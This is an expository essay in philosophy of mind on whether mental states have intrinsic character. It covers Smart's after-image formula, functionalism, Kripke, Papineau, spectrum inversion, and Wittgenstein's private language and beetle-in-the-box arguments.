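# Can the inner character of a mental state be specified without its environment or objects?

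## Intrinsic and relational descriptions of a mental state

People describe most of their experiences by naming something else, as in the smell of lemon, a stabbing pain, or the look of an orange. It is similarly hard to say what somebody believes without naming what the belief is about. Philosophers of mind disagree about why. It could be a habit of language, convenient for talking to people who have had the same experiences, or it could be a sign that experiences and thoughts have no character apart from their causes and objects.

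The disagreement concerns two features of mental states. One is phenomenal character, which is what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, the philosopher Michael Tye imagines someone in a paint store staring at a bright turquoise patch and then at a dull brown one. What it is like for that person changes, and this is a change in phenomenal character. Running a finger over sandpaper and becoming extremely angry also have phenomenal characters. Many writers use the word "qualia" here, but Tye distinguishes four senses of it, and in some of them qualia are by definition intrinsic, or even nonphysical. The term "phenomenal character" leaves both questions open.

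An intentional state is a mental state that is about something; the term has little to do with intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry describes intentionality as the power of minds to be about things, to represent them or to stand for them. For example, a belief that there is water in the kettle is about water. The belief's content is what it presents as being so, and this content is accurate if the kettle has water in it and inaccurate if it is empty.

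Many mental states both represent something and feel a certain way. Seeing a peach on the kitchen counter, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, does both. It is less clear that merely believing there is a peach on the counter feels like anything. Galen Strawson thinks that understanding a sentence, or suddenly remembering something, is a kind of experience in its own right. Tye disagrees. He thinks a thought has no phenomenal character apart from that of the inner voice, images and emotions that come with it.

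### What fixes a state and how people describe it

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of anything outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the usual example, that mass is intrinsic and weight is not. Under a test offered by David Lewis, perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but duplicates in different surroundings will differ in some of their other properties. An atom-for-atom copy of a brick, placed on the Moon, would have the same mass as the original on Earth but weigh less. Being an uncle and being six metres from a rhododendron also fail the test.

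The test must compare all possible duplicates, not only actual ones. Suppose that no man has a mass of 500 kg. Then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are popular 500 kg men, so a test limited to actual duplicates would count being a popular 500 kg man as intrinsic, even though popularity depends on other people. The test is also somewhat circular as a definition, because a perfect duplicate is a thing with all the same intrinsic properties, but it still works well enough as a guide.

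People often confuse two questions about mental states. The first is what determines a state's character, and in particular whether a perfect duplicate of the subject in other surroundings would be in a state of the same character. The second is whether anyone can describe the state without mentioning something outside it. Answering no to the second question does not settle the first, as the history of the kilogram shows.

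From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, so anyone who said that a sack of flour had a mass of one kilogram was comparing it with that cylinder. Philosophers still usually count mass as intrinsic, because a duplicate sack in a universe without the cylinder would have had the same mass, even though nobody there could have described it by comparison with the cylinder.

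According to the BIPM's *Historical perspective* on the unit, checks between 1989 and 1991 confirmed that the mass of the cylinder's official copies was drifting away from that of the original, with a median difference of about 25 micrograms. If the original had lost a little metal and nothing else had changed, every sack of flour in the world would have had a slightly higher mass in kilograms, even though the flour itself was the same. Peter Geach called this kind of change "mere Cambridge change". A common example is Socrates's wife Xanthippe, who became a widow when he died, without undergoing any real change herself.

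The General Conference on Weights and Measures abolished the old definition of the kilogram with effect from 20 May 2019 (CGPM, 2018). The kilogram is now defined by a fixed numerical value for the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, together with the definitions of the metre and the second. The mass of the old cylinder now has to be measured by experiment. Giving the mass of a sack of flour in kilograms still describes the sack partly in terms of something else, and changing the definition did not change the mass of any sack.

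"Having the same mass as the cylinder" is a relational description because it picks something out by its relation to something else. Such a description can still name an intrinsic property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* entry makes a similar point about names. Someone can introduce the name "Eugene Cernan" as referring to the last man to walk on the Moon, but Cernan would have been the same man had he stayed at home. The description only tells the listener who the name refers to. Similarly, a philosopher can introduce a name for the phenomenal character of certain experiences by mentioning how crimson things look, without making crimson things part of the name's meaning. J. J. C. Smart's formula for reporting an orange after-image is also a relational description, because it compares having the after-image with what goes on in someone who sees an orange.

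But not every relational description works like the kilogram. Donald Davidson's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Externalism About the Mind*, is sunburn. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical patch on someone else, caused by a lamp, is not sunburn. The sunburn is still located on the skin, even though being sunburn depends on the sun. A patient can also pick out her sunburn without mentioning the sun, by pointing to her shoulder and complaining that she has got "this" again. So people can describe an intrinsic property in relational terms, and they can pick out a relational kind by pointing. The way people talk about pains and beliefs therefore leaves open whether these states are more like mass or more like sunburn.

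### Relations within a subject and relations to the world

The word "relational" is also ambiguous. A property can be both relational and intrinsic. Most people, for example, have legs longer than their arms. This is a relation between parts of one person, so any perfect duplicate of that person has the property too.

A description of a mental state can refer to the person's other mental states without referring to anything outside the person. For example, we can say that a person's experience of orange is more like their experience of red than their experience of blue. But if we say that rain on the window caused their belief about water, we are describing a relation between the person and the world.

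The distinction matters most for functionalism, the theory that defines a mental state by its causal role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this role consists of causal relations to sensory stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, for instance, is a response to certain stimuli that warns of danger and causes avoidance. Whether such a role lies inside the subject depends on where the stimuli begin and where the behaviour ends, and functionalists can take either of two views. If the stimulus is a signal in a nerve ending and the behaviour is a signal to a muscle, the entire role fits inside the body, and a duplicate under the same laws of nature shares it. If the stimulus is a tomato and the behaviour is picking it, a duplicate in a place without tomatoes may lack the role.

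The boundary between a thinker and the environment is hard to define. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, considers several proposals and rejects them all. The obvious one is that a property is intrinsic to a thinker if it is a physical property inside the thinker's skin. But this would classify Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, as an externalist, because he denied that thoughts depend on any physical properties. Dropping the word "physical" raises a different problem, which Katalin Farkas identified. She imagined twins in 1750 who are alike except for the bacterium that causes a brain disease they both call "meningitis". If the twins are thinking about different diseases, the bacterium seems to be the kind of factor that externalists have in mind, yet it is inside the skull. Gertler concludes that there is no single thesis of internalism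 or of externalism, and that philosophers should give up the debate in its present form.

Gomes and Parrott are less pessimistic in *On Being Internally the Same*. They propose that two subjects are internally the same because of facts about their epistemic capacities, roughly what they are able to know, and not because of shared physical properties. The best-known thought experiments mostly avoid the difficulty by stipulating that the two bodies match particle for particle but differ in their surroundings or their past.

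### Internalism and externalism

Phenomenal internalism is the view that internal duplicates must have experiences of the same phenomenal character. Phenomenal externalism is the view that their experiences can differ in character because the duplicates have different surroundings or histories. Internalism is intuitive, since it is hard to see how one of two people could have a headache and the other not unless something was different inside them. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, favours internalism but thinks that intuitions like this one cannot establish it. He lists Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Tye among the externalists, who hold, roughly, that an experience has its character because it represents properties in the world that the subject's internal states normally detect.

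Tye later went further, holding that the phenomenal character of the experience of red "just is red" (quoted in Speaks 2015, *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*). He drew this conclusion from transparency, the claim that attending to an experience reveals only the objects and qualities it presents. Speaks suspects that this view only restates the older theory.

Internalists differ over how strictly a subject's intrinsic properties fix phenomenal character. In Pautz's formulation, it is impossible for a subject's intrinsic duplicate to differ in phenomenal character. Speaks (2009), in *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism*, gives a weaker version, in which intrinsic properties fix phenomenal character together with the laws of nature. Someone who thinks that brains give rise to experience only because of a law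 that could have been different can accept Speaks's version but not Pautz's.

Views about content divide in a parallel way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* entry describes content externalism as the view that having certain beliefs requires being "related to the environment in the right way". Content internalists hold that what a subject believes depends only on the subject's intrinsic properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* entry adds that internalists typically take content to be narrow, meaning that all internal duplicates share it, whereas wide content also depends on the environment or history. Externalism requires only that some contents depend on the environment, so an internalist has to show that none do. Gertler cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority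 of philosophers called themselves externalists about content.

Speaks is an internalist about phenomenal character and an externalist about content, and he points out that together these views allow perceptual experiences with the same character to differ in content. If internalism about character is true, duplicates have experiences with the same phenomenal character. If externalism about perceptual content is true, their experiences may represent different things. So anyone who thinks that the character and content of a perceptual experience always go together has to give up one of the other two views.

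The spectrum inversion thought experiment concerns character more directly. Norma and Abby both call Coke cans "red" and Heineken bottles "green", but Abby's experience of seeing a Coke can has the same character as Norma's experience of seeing a Heineken bottle, and vice versa. If this is possible, two people can apply every colour word to the same things without having the same colour experiences. John Locke described such a case in 1689, using a violet and a marigold, and supposed that the two people's organs differed in structure. They are therefore not duplicates, so a phenomenal internalist can accept his story.

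This affects how we judge a computer that produces the sentence "that looks red". People settled the use of those words by reference to tomatoes and fire engines, and the case of Norma and Abby is a reason not to infer phenomenal character from such words, even between two people who both have colour experiences. We could examine the machine's inner workings instead, but how much they could reveal depends on what fixes the character of a state. If internal functional role fixes it, a machine with the right organisation has the experience, whatever its parts are made of. Ned Block doubted this. He imagined a robot run by a billion people, each pressing buttons to do the job of one neuron, so that the network had the same functional organisation as a brain. He thought it very odd to suppose that the robot could feel pain. Lycan replied that the idea seems odd because we look at the tiny parts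 instead of the whole system.

On Dretske's kind of externalism, a mental state's inner workings would not be enough to specify its character. Pautz explains that Dretske ties representation to what a state acquired the function of detecting through evolution. Even a perfect duplicate of a living person would therefore have no interesting experiences if it came together by chance and had no history. Someone who accepts that account could know everything about how a machine works today and still have to ask what its internal states are for and how they acquired those functions.

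## An orange after-image described by its usual cause

Someone who stares at a bright lamp and then turns to a blank wall will usually see an after-image, a coloured patch that moves with their eyes. There is nothing on the wall, and nobody else can see the patch. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, asked what people are reporting when they say they have an after-image that is yellowish towards its edge and orange towards its centre.

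Smart found in Wittgenstein the view that people who say they are in pain or have an after-image are not reporting anything. On this view, "I am in pain" is a sophisticated sort of wince, and "I have an orange after-image" expresses a temptation to say that there is an orange patch on the wall. Smart liked this view because it adds nothing to the world beyond bodies and their behaviour, but he could not quite believe it. It seemed to him that people who describe their after-images really are reporting something. He also could not believe that physics would explain everything except sensations, so he proposed that these people are reporting a process in the brain.

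He did not claim that "after-image" means the same as some phrase about the brain. "Lightning" does not mean "electric discharge" either, and people talked about lightning long before anyone knew what it was. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, but he could still make true statements about his sensations.

Smart was most worried by an objection that he thought came from Max Black. People who discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star start with two ways of picking out the planet, each relying on one of its properties, such as being visible at dawn. According to the objection, the same should be true of the after-image. The person who has it may know nothing about neurons, so they must pick out the experience by some property that is missing from any description of the brain. The obvious candidate is its felt orangeness. If this is right, then even if the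 experience is a brain process, it has a nonphysical property.

### Smart's formula

Smart replied that the person picks out the experience by its usual cause rather than by any such property. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" they are awake, with their eyes open, and an orange is in front of them in good light. U. T. Place, who had discussed the subject with Smart in Adelaide, had already published a similar formula, in which the person reports having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a patch of light of that colour. Smart's version avoids the word "experience", which a critic could take to name something nonphysical.

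Smart called the words of his formula "topic-neutral", a term he adapted from Gilbert Ryle, who applied it to words like "if", "not" and "because". If you overheard only those words in a conversation, you could not tell whether the speakers were discussing geology or theology. Smart used the term more narrowly, as he explained much later in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, for words that are neutral between physicalism and dualism, such as "going on", "waxing" and "intermittent". A person who says that someone is in the room may be truly reporting that the doctor is there, even if they have never heard of doctors. In the same way, a person can report a brain process as "something going on".

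The formula would be no use if "orange" meant "having the power to cause orange experiences", because the report would then describe the experience in terms of itself. Smart therefore explained colour words by what people can tell apart. Roughly, to call a thing red is to say that a normal observer would not easily pick it out of a clump of geranium petals, but would pick it out of a clump of lettuce leaves. One observer is more normal than another if he can tell apart colours that the other cannot. Even a colour-blind person can apply this test by using somebody else as a "color meter".

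A surgeon who looked into the person's brain would see nothing yellowish-orange. Smart accepted this because the experience of having an orange after-image is not itself orange, just as the experience of seeing green wallpaper is not green. We describe such experiences indirectly, in words for material objects, and Smart held that there is no "phenomenal language", no vocabulary for the qualities of the experiences themselves. He thought that we learn to describe experiences mostly by holding back claims about objects. Someone tempted to say that a pin is sticking into them learns to say that it only feels as if one is. J. R. Smythies had claimed that people could learn a language for appearances independently of words for objects. Smart doubted this because a teacher needs some public sign that the pupil has got a rule wrong.

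Philosophers sometimes call the bare qualities of sensations "raw feels". Smart's explanation of why they are so hard to describe runs as follows:

1. A person who reports an orange after-image is reporting something that is really going on.
2. The person says only that it is like what goes on when they see an orange.
3. People can report that two things are alike without knowing or mentioning the properties that make them alike.
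4. So the person can give a true report without mentioning any property of the experience itself.
5. All reports of sensations are like this, because there is no phenomenal language.
6. That is why nobody seems able to pin any properties on raw feels.

Smart denied that the last step means raw feels have no properties. He wrote that they are "colorless for the very same reason that *something* is colorless". A person who says that "something" is in the cupboard has not told us its shape, but it has one. If sensations are brain processes, they have many properties, and the report leaves them all out. A perfect duplicate of the brain would presumably share these properties, even if it had never been near an orange. The formula would then mention the orange to describe something that does not depend on it, as the old definition of the kilogram mentioned a platinum cylinder.

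The argument also does not show that the unmentioned properties are physical. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, points out that if there were immaterial orange qualia, people could still refer to them in topic-neutral words, as properties like the ones they typically have when they see an orange. So Smart had answered Black's argument for dualism but still needed a reason to reject dualism, and his reason was simplicity. He thought no experiment could decide between his theory and the view that sensations are nonphysical by-products of the brain. He compared the by-product view to Philip Gosse's theory that the earth was created about 4000 B.C. with the fossils already in its rocks.

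### Alike in what respect?

Smart said that the strength of his reply depended on step 3, and that he was not sure step 3 was true. For that reason, he called Black's objection the strongest of the eight he discussed.

Everyday experience gives step 3 some support. People often notice that a stranger resembles a friend before they can say whether the likeness is in the jaw or the walk. But they can usually find the shared feature if they keep looking. With the after-image, however closely people attend to it, they seem to find no way in which having it is like seeing an orange, apart from the colour.

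Byrne (2023), in *Papineau on Sensory Experience*, insists that similarity is always similarity in some respect. Smart can agree, because on his theory the two brain processes do share some feature. He needs only that people can respond to this feature without knowing what it is, and there is nothing mysterious about a brain sorting its own states in this way.

A bigger problem is that the formula is too easy to satisfy. A person looking at an orange has a beating heart, and so does a person with a purple after-image, so something is going on in the second person that is like what goes on in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that David Chalmers turned this into a dilemma. If "something going on" covers everything in the body, the formula does not capture what the person is reporting, but if it covers only experiences, the formula is no longer topic-neutral.

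Smart answered by stressing the word "typically". Hearts beat at other times too, so a heartbeat is not typical of seeing an orange. This helps but is probably not enough, because seeing an orange might also typically make someone think of breakfast, and a thought of breakfast is not an orange after-image.

Maxwell (1968), in *Understanding Sensations*, agreed with Smart that sensations are brain processes but thought that people know more about them than Smart allowed. A person with the after-image also knows that it is just as if they were perceiving a yellowish-orange patch. That is, they are in a state in which they would be perceiving such a patch if the other conditions for perception held, such as their eyes being open and a real patch being on the wall. This gives the missing respect while remaining topic-neutral, and it rules out heartbeats and thoughts of breakfast.

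Maxwell also described someone whom this does not fit, a woman born blind whose doctors have just cured her. She has a sensation that she will later describe as being of a yellowish-orange patch. She does not yet fully understand the word "orange", so she cannot know that it is just as if she were perceiving something orange. But she could presumably tell that two such sensations in a row were alike. On Smart's account, she would be judging them alike without any idea how. Maxwell found it more plausible that she already knows something about what is going on in her. He concluded that no physical description can convey certain facts about sensations, even though sensations are brain processes. His account of the woman is more natural, but it is hard to say exactly what she knows, since she has no words for it yet.

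Inverted spectra raise a related difficulty. Suppose that Norma and Abby, whose colour experiences are swapped, both report an orange after-image. Each is right to say that what is going on in her is like what goes on when she sees an orange, because she is comparing her present state with her own earlier ones. So the formula fits both, although their experiences differ in character. Smart later admitted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that his early account of colour was too behaviourist to deal with this problem.

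The point holds even if the swap is detectable. *Introspection and Phenomenal Character* relies only on the possibility that different creatures' experiences of the same colours differ in character without any creature misperceiving those colours. Maxwell suggested how someone might, in principle, detect a difference. If the process in Norma's brain and the process in Abby's brain occurred one after the other in a third person's brain, that person could judge whether the two felt alike. This assumes that processes which feel alike to one person will feel alike to everyone, which Maxwell thought we could test. If he is right, Norma and Abby could agree about every use of every colour word and there would still be a fact, inside their heads, about whether their experiences match.

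### Definition by causal role

Polger argues that Smart meant his formula only to explain how talk about sensations works, not to translate it. David Lewis and David Armstrong went further and defined mental states by their causes and effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Smart and Place at first applied their theory only to mental concepts that seemed to resist a behaviourist treatment, especially sensations. Armstrong extended it to beliefs and desires.

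In a 1966 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lewis wrote that an experience is defined by its causal role, "its syndrome of most typical causes and effects". If a brain state turns out to have the causal role of pain, it is pain by definition. So Lewis did not need the appeal to simplicity that Smart had needed to identify sensations with brain processes.

One difficulty is that the effects of a mental state usually include other mental states. Pain makes people want relief, and a definition of wanting relief might have to mention pain. Lewis dealt with this in 1972 by borrowing a technique from F. P. Ramsey. He proposed collecting the commonplaces that everyone accepts about the mind and treating them as a theory. Here is a very small one:

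*Injury typically causes pain, pain typically causes a desire for relief, and a desire for relief typically makes people take painkillers.*

We then replace each mental term with a variable:

*There are states x and y such that injury typically causes x, x typically causes y, and y typically makes people take painkillers.*

If we call the whole theory T, this has the form ∃x∃y T(x, y). Pain is whatever state takes the place of x, and the desire for relief is whatever state takes the place of y. No mental words are left, so the definitions are not circular.

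*Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes Armstrong as conceding a good deal to behaviourism but treating mental states as inner causes. Armstrong thought that perceiving something is coming to believe it through the senses, and that bodily sensations are perceptions of one's own body. On this view, a man can seem to have a pain in an amputated foot because perceptions can be mistaken.

Causal roles specify how having an orange after-image is like seeing an orange, which Smart's formula left open. Both involve a state of the kind that orange things typically cause and that typically leads people to believe something orange is in front of them, though in this case a lamp caused the after-image. But Norma and Abby each have a state with this role, so the role cannot distinguish their experiences. Anyone who thinks the role settles the character of an experience has to deny that Norma and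 Abby are possible as described.

Philosophers also differ on whether the experience is a causal role or the state that fills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a mental state to a box marked "amplifier" in a circuit diagram, which an engineer can fill with a valve or a transistor. Lewis and Armstrong identified the experience with whatever fills the box, which in people is a brain state. Functionalists usually identify it with the role. On Lewis's version, pain is a state inside the head, but it counts as pain because of its typical causes and effects. It is a little like sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn because the sun caused it. Smart granted the advantages of Lewis's approach but thought that his own earlier theory might deal more directly with reports of experience. Someone who reports a toothache seems to be talking about the state itself,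 not about the fact that some state has a certain role.

### Kripke on heat and pain

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving the word's meaning. His main example was "one metre", which someone can introduce as the length of a certain bar in Paris at a certain time. This description picks out the length to call a metre, but it isn't what "one metre" means, because the bar could have been hotter at that time and therefore slightly longer than a metre.

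Kripke thought that people pick out heat in a similar way, as the thing that causes a certain sensation in them. Physicists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke said that when we seem to imagine this motion without heat, we are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, since heat could exist without anyone to feel it.

Pain is different, according to Kripke, because we pick it out by its feel, which it could not lack. Anything that feels like pain is pain. So if we can imagine a brain process without pain, we cannot explain this away as imagining a pain that nobody feels. Kripke argued that if two things are identical, they could not have been distinct, and concluded that if the brain process could occur without the pain, the two are not the same thing. He also thought it absurd that a particular pain could have existed without being a pain, as Lewis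 and Armstrong seemed to allow when they made being a pain depend on a state's causes and effects.

This argument has not persuaded most physicalists. Polger notes that an identity theorist denies that the brain process could occur without the pain, and that simply asserting the opposite does no good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Smart suggested that a pain could exist without being felt as pain. Someone might be aware of a damaged tooth without being aware of that awareness, much as a long-distance truck driver can watch the road for miles without noticing it. This sounds odd as a description of pain, and Kripke would presumably have said that such a person was not in pain.

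The distinction between fixing a reference and giving a meaning is useful even to people who reject Kripke's conclusion about the brain. If "what goes on when I see an orange" only fixes the reference, then Norma and Abby can use the same words to pick out experiences that differ in character, just as two people can both say "my mother" and refer to different women.

Kripke claims that we pick out pain by its feel, but this leaves open what the feel depends on. Fred Dretske could agree with Kripke and still hold that a duplicate with no evolutionary history would feel nothing.

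### Describing an experience by the beliefs it prompts

In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Papineau (2023) holds that sensory experiences are intrinsic states that represent the world only contingently, as sentences do. It may then seem strange that people describe their experiences in words for lemons and oranges. Papineau's explanation is that introspection is a kind of thinking, and that people usually characterise an experience by noticing what beliefs it inclines them to form. A person says their after-image is orange because they are inclined to believe there is something orange on the wall. Since that belief is about the wall, they describe the experience in words for the colours of walls.

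People must be able to resist the inclination, because a person who knows about after-images does not believe that there is anything on the wall. Smart described a similar temptation, but mostly to explain what people say about their experiences, while Papineau is explaining how people know about them. Papineau's explanation also identifies a way in which having the after-image is like seeing an orange, since both incline the person to the same belief. It assumes that people can tell what they believe and which experience a belief came from, and Papineau relies on other theories for that.

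Byrne asks which intrinsic property Papineau means by the experience of seeing a yellow ball. It cannot be the property of seeing the ball, because that requires a ball. "Seeming to see a yellow ball" is a better candidate, but one might think that anybody who seems to see a yellow ball must have some inclination to believe that one is there. Papineau cannot accept that this must be so, because he thinks that a duplicate of his brain formed by chance in outer space would share his experiences although its states would represent nothing. Byrne points out that the duplicate would then have no inclination to believe in a yellow ball.

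Papineau can accept that his way of describing experiences would not work for the duplicate. The metre bar in Paris could have had a different length, but it was still a good way to show people what a metre was. Similarly, we can use an inclination to believe in a yellow ball to identify which experience someone is having, even if the experience could occur without the inclination. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, distinguishes an experience's intrinsic properties from its property of representing a yellow ball. People can identify the intrinsic state by what it represents.

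Maxwell's newly sighted woman is a harder test. She cannot be inclined to believe that something is orange if she does not yet have the concept of orange. According to Papineau, new experiences lead people to form concepts for recognising colours in the world, which they then use to form concepts of the experiences. So the woman would first learn to recognise a colour when she saw it again, and only afterwards think about her experience of it. This is a believable account of how she learns, but Maxwell would say that she knew something about her sensation before she formed either concept.

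Papineau's account explains why we have so few words for the qualities of experience, but the explanation holds whether or not those qualities are intrinsic. Michael Tye, who thinks that the character of an experience of red just is red, could accept that we describe our experiences by the beliefs they prompt. He would add that these beliefs are a good guide to an experience's character because they are about the colours that make up that character.

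## A private diary, and words for smells and pains

Smart thought that people have no vocabulary for the qualities of their experiences and have to compare them with things like oranges and pins. This could be an accident, just as English happens to lack an everyday word for the day after tomorrow. If so, somebody could invent the missing words. In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a person trying to invent such a word and thought the attempt would fail.

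### The diary

A man has a certain sensation from time to time and records it by writing "S" in his diary each day it occurs. He can't define "S" in other words, and he can't point to the sensation as he might point to a chair. But he can concentrate on it while he writes the sign, which seems to be a way of pointing inwardly.

Wittgenstein thought that this was only a ceremony. It is meant to fix in the man's mind the connection between the sign and the sensation, so that he gets the connection right in future. But nothing in the case distinguishes getting it right from seeming to get it right, so Wittgenstein concluded that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

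Wittgenstein's argument is about a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so nobody else could understand the words. It does not apply to ordinary words for sensations. Children learn to say that something hurts from adults who see them fall over and cry. If the diarist were using "S" as shorthand for toothache, he would be using a public word, but "S" is supposed to have no connection with injuries, behaviour or anything else that other people could notice.

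Philosophers read the argument in two main ways. On one reading, the man has no way to check his entries. Suppose he writes "S" on Monday, has a sensation on Thursday, and wonders whether it is the same one. He can compare it only with his memory of Monday's sensation, and if that memory has changed, he will make a mistake without noticing. Someone who half remembers the time of a train can check the timetable, but the diarist has no record of the sensation that is independent of his memory. Wittgenstein compared him to a person who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

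A. J. Ayer replied that all checking must end somewhere. The person at the station must recognise the figures on the timetable, and if every act of recognition needed an independent check, nobody could check anything. This is a good reply to an argument about unreliable memory. If "S" already meant one kind of sensation on Monday, then Thursday's entry is either right or wrong, even if the man can never find out which. Denying this requires holding that a claim is meaningless unless somebody could check it, a principle few philosophers now accept.

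On the other reading, which Anthony Kenny defended, the man has already failed to give "S" a meaning on Monday. Say he has a mild throbbing pain behind his left eye, concentrates on it and writes "S". He might have named pains behind the left eye, throbbing pains anywhere, headaches, or discomfort in general, since all of these fit what he feels. Pointing at objects has the same problem. Someone who points to two nuts and says "two" might be naming the nuts. But a teacher can explain that "two" is a number, and can correct a pupil who later uses it for a single nut. The diarist could tell himself that "S" names a sensation, but "sensation" is a word from the public language. On this reading even a perfect memory would not help him, because on Monday he gave "S" no definite meaning to remember.

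The second reading is harder to answer. One possible answer is that the man's habits determine what "S" means, so that if he goes on to write "S" for throbbing pains and never for dull ones, it means throbbing pains. But his habits include his mistakes. If he tends to write "S" for dull pains when he is tired, we need some reason to call those entries wrong instead of concluding that "S" also covers dull pains in tired people. There may be such a reason. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast gives a false alarm, because it is meant to detect fires, and perhaps something in the man's brain is similarly meant to detect throbbing pains. But then what "S" means depends on how that part of his brain works and what it is for, neither of which was settled by his act of concentration.

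If the argument succeeds on either reading, it limits how people can give words a meaning, but not obviously which sensations they can have. The man's pain on Thursday may be exactly like his pain on Monday, whatever he can write about it. A follower of Wittgenstein would object that "exactly like" also needs a public standard. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who uses the phrase, but it would be odd if the man could not have the same kind of pain twice until somebody had set the standard.

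### The beetle in the box

Later, in section 270, Wittgenstein imagined the diarist discovering that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. The man can now announce a rise in his blood pressure without looking at the instrument, so "S" has a use. But Wittgenstein added that it no longer matters whether the man has recognised his sensation correctly, as long as his blood pressure rises when he writes "S".

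The story of the beetle, in section 293, has the same pattern. Everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and people say they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. They might all have different things in their boxes, the things might keep changing, or some boxes might be empty. If these people still have a use for the word "beetle", they are not using it as the name of the thing in the box.

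Wittgenstein concluded that the sensation drops out of the discussion *if* we suppose that sensation words name private objects, and he thought we should not suppose this. Although his conclusion can sound like a denial that anybody has sensations, Closer To Truth's *Wittgenstein's Grammatical Fiction* explains that he did not deny pain or imagery, only that people understand talk about them by naming items in a private mental theatre.

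Norma and Abby, whose colour experiences are swapped, are like two people with different things in their boxes. But in the story, nobody can look into another person's box. This suits a dualist's view of experience better than a physicalist's, since surgeons can look into heads. Looking into a head may not be enough, though, because the surgeon still has to work out which experience goes with which brain process, probably starting with what the patient reports.

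Stern's *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum* translates a 1937 manuscript in which Wittgenstein described a similar case where somebody does look. Everyone has from birth a board of colour samples that nobody else can see. When a child learns the word "red", he writes it next to one of the samples, and from then on he consults the board whenever he has to name a colour. He says that leaves are green in summer and turn yellow and red in autumn, and he passes every test. Then we somehow discover that he wrote "red" next to a green sample. Wittgenstein asked why we should say that the child meant green all along, given that nobody ever used the position of the word on the board to decide what a speaker meant.

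P. M. S. Hacker calls this a *reductio ad absurdum* of private samples. Stern finds no contradiction in the story and thinks it only makes the idea of private samples look bizarre. Wittgenstein seems right that the man means red by "red". But it is still a fact about him that he looks at a green sample every time he uses the word, and anyone who wanted to know what he was looking at, rather than what he meant, would need to see the board.

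### Phenomenal concepts

Many philosophers think that people can form a concept of an experience, called a phenomenal concept, simply by having the experience. The usual example is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything that science can tell her about seeing red but has spent her whole life in a black and white laboratory. One day someone shows her a red rose, and she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that the experience must therefore have a property that is not material, since she already knew about all the material ones. David Lewis thought that she gains only an ability, such as being able to recognise or imagine red. Papineau thinks that she gains a new concept of an experience that she already knew about under a scientific description.

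Prinz and Pris, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument*, discuss a variation on the story closer to the diary. Marianna has led the same life as Mary, but she sees a piece of red paper and nobody tells her what colour it is. She calls her experience "senso". She can now think that everybody else she knows has had senso before, which she could not have thought using only her scientific concepts. When someone tells her the paper is red, she discovers that senso is the experience she has been reading about for years.

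"Senso" seems very similar to Wittgenstein's "S". Papineau accepts that phenomenal concepts conflict with Wittgenstein's argument, but he thinks the argument sets the standard of meaningfulness too high.

Philosophers have offered two explanations of how a phenomenal concept could pick out an experience without describing it. Brian Loar developed the first, on which the concept is an ability to recognise the experience when it comes back. A person can think "that one again" about an odd taste without knowing what causes it. The second explanation is that people think about an experience by re-using it. Someone who thinks about the smell of lemon calls up a faint version of the smell and lets it stand for all experiences of that kind, much as we mention a word by writing it between quotation marks.

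According to the recognition account, on Monday the diarist named whatever his ability to recognise things responds to. But as with the smoke alarm, the account has to explain which responses count as mistakes. On the re-use account, he has a sample he can keep, but the sample does not determine how it should be used. A faint throbbing pain, for example, is a sample of both throbbing pain and pain in general. The board of colour samples has the same problem.

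Prinz and Pris make a related objection to Papineau. A single experience can count as seeing something coloured, seeing red and seeing a particular shade of red, so having it for the first time can't give Marianna a ready-made concept of it. She has to form the concept, perhaps over many repetitions, and she may fail. They think Wittgenstein was criticising failures of this kind and that phenomenal concepts are otherwise compatible with what he wrote. In their view, a concept is a rule for identifying something. Other people must be able in principle to check whether Marianna is following her rule, but she doesn't need to consult them each time.

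This seems a sensible compromise, although it means that "senso" was never a word in a private language. Other people can find out that red paper causes senso, and Marianna already had the concept of an experience before she named this one. Her case shows that a person can name an experience without mentioning or even knowing its cause, but not that anyone could do so without first learning a language from other people.

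De Sá Pereira (2016), in *What We Can Learn about Phenomenal Concepts from Wittgenstein's Private Language*, thinks the diary argument depends on an unstated premise that experiences are transparent, in the sense that a person cannot point to a mental state and wonder "What is that?" If the premise is true, the man who tries to concentrate on his sensation ends up attending to the region behind his left eye. The premise would help Wittgenstein, but many people who believe in intrinsic qualities of experience reject it, because they think one can attend to how a pain feels as well as to where it is.

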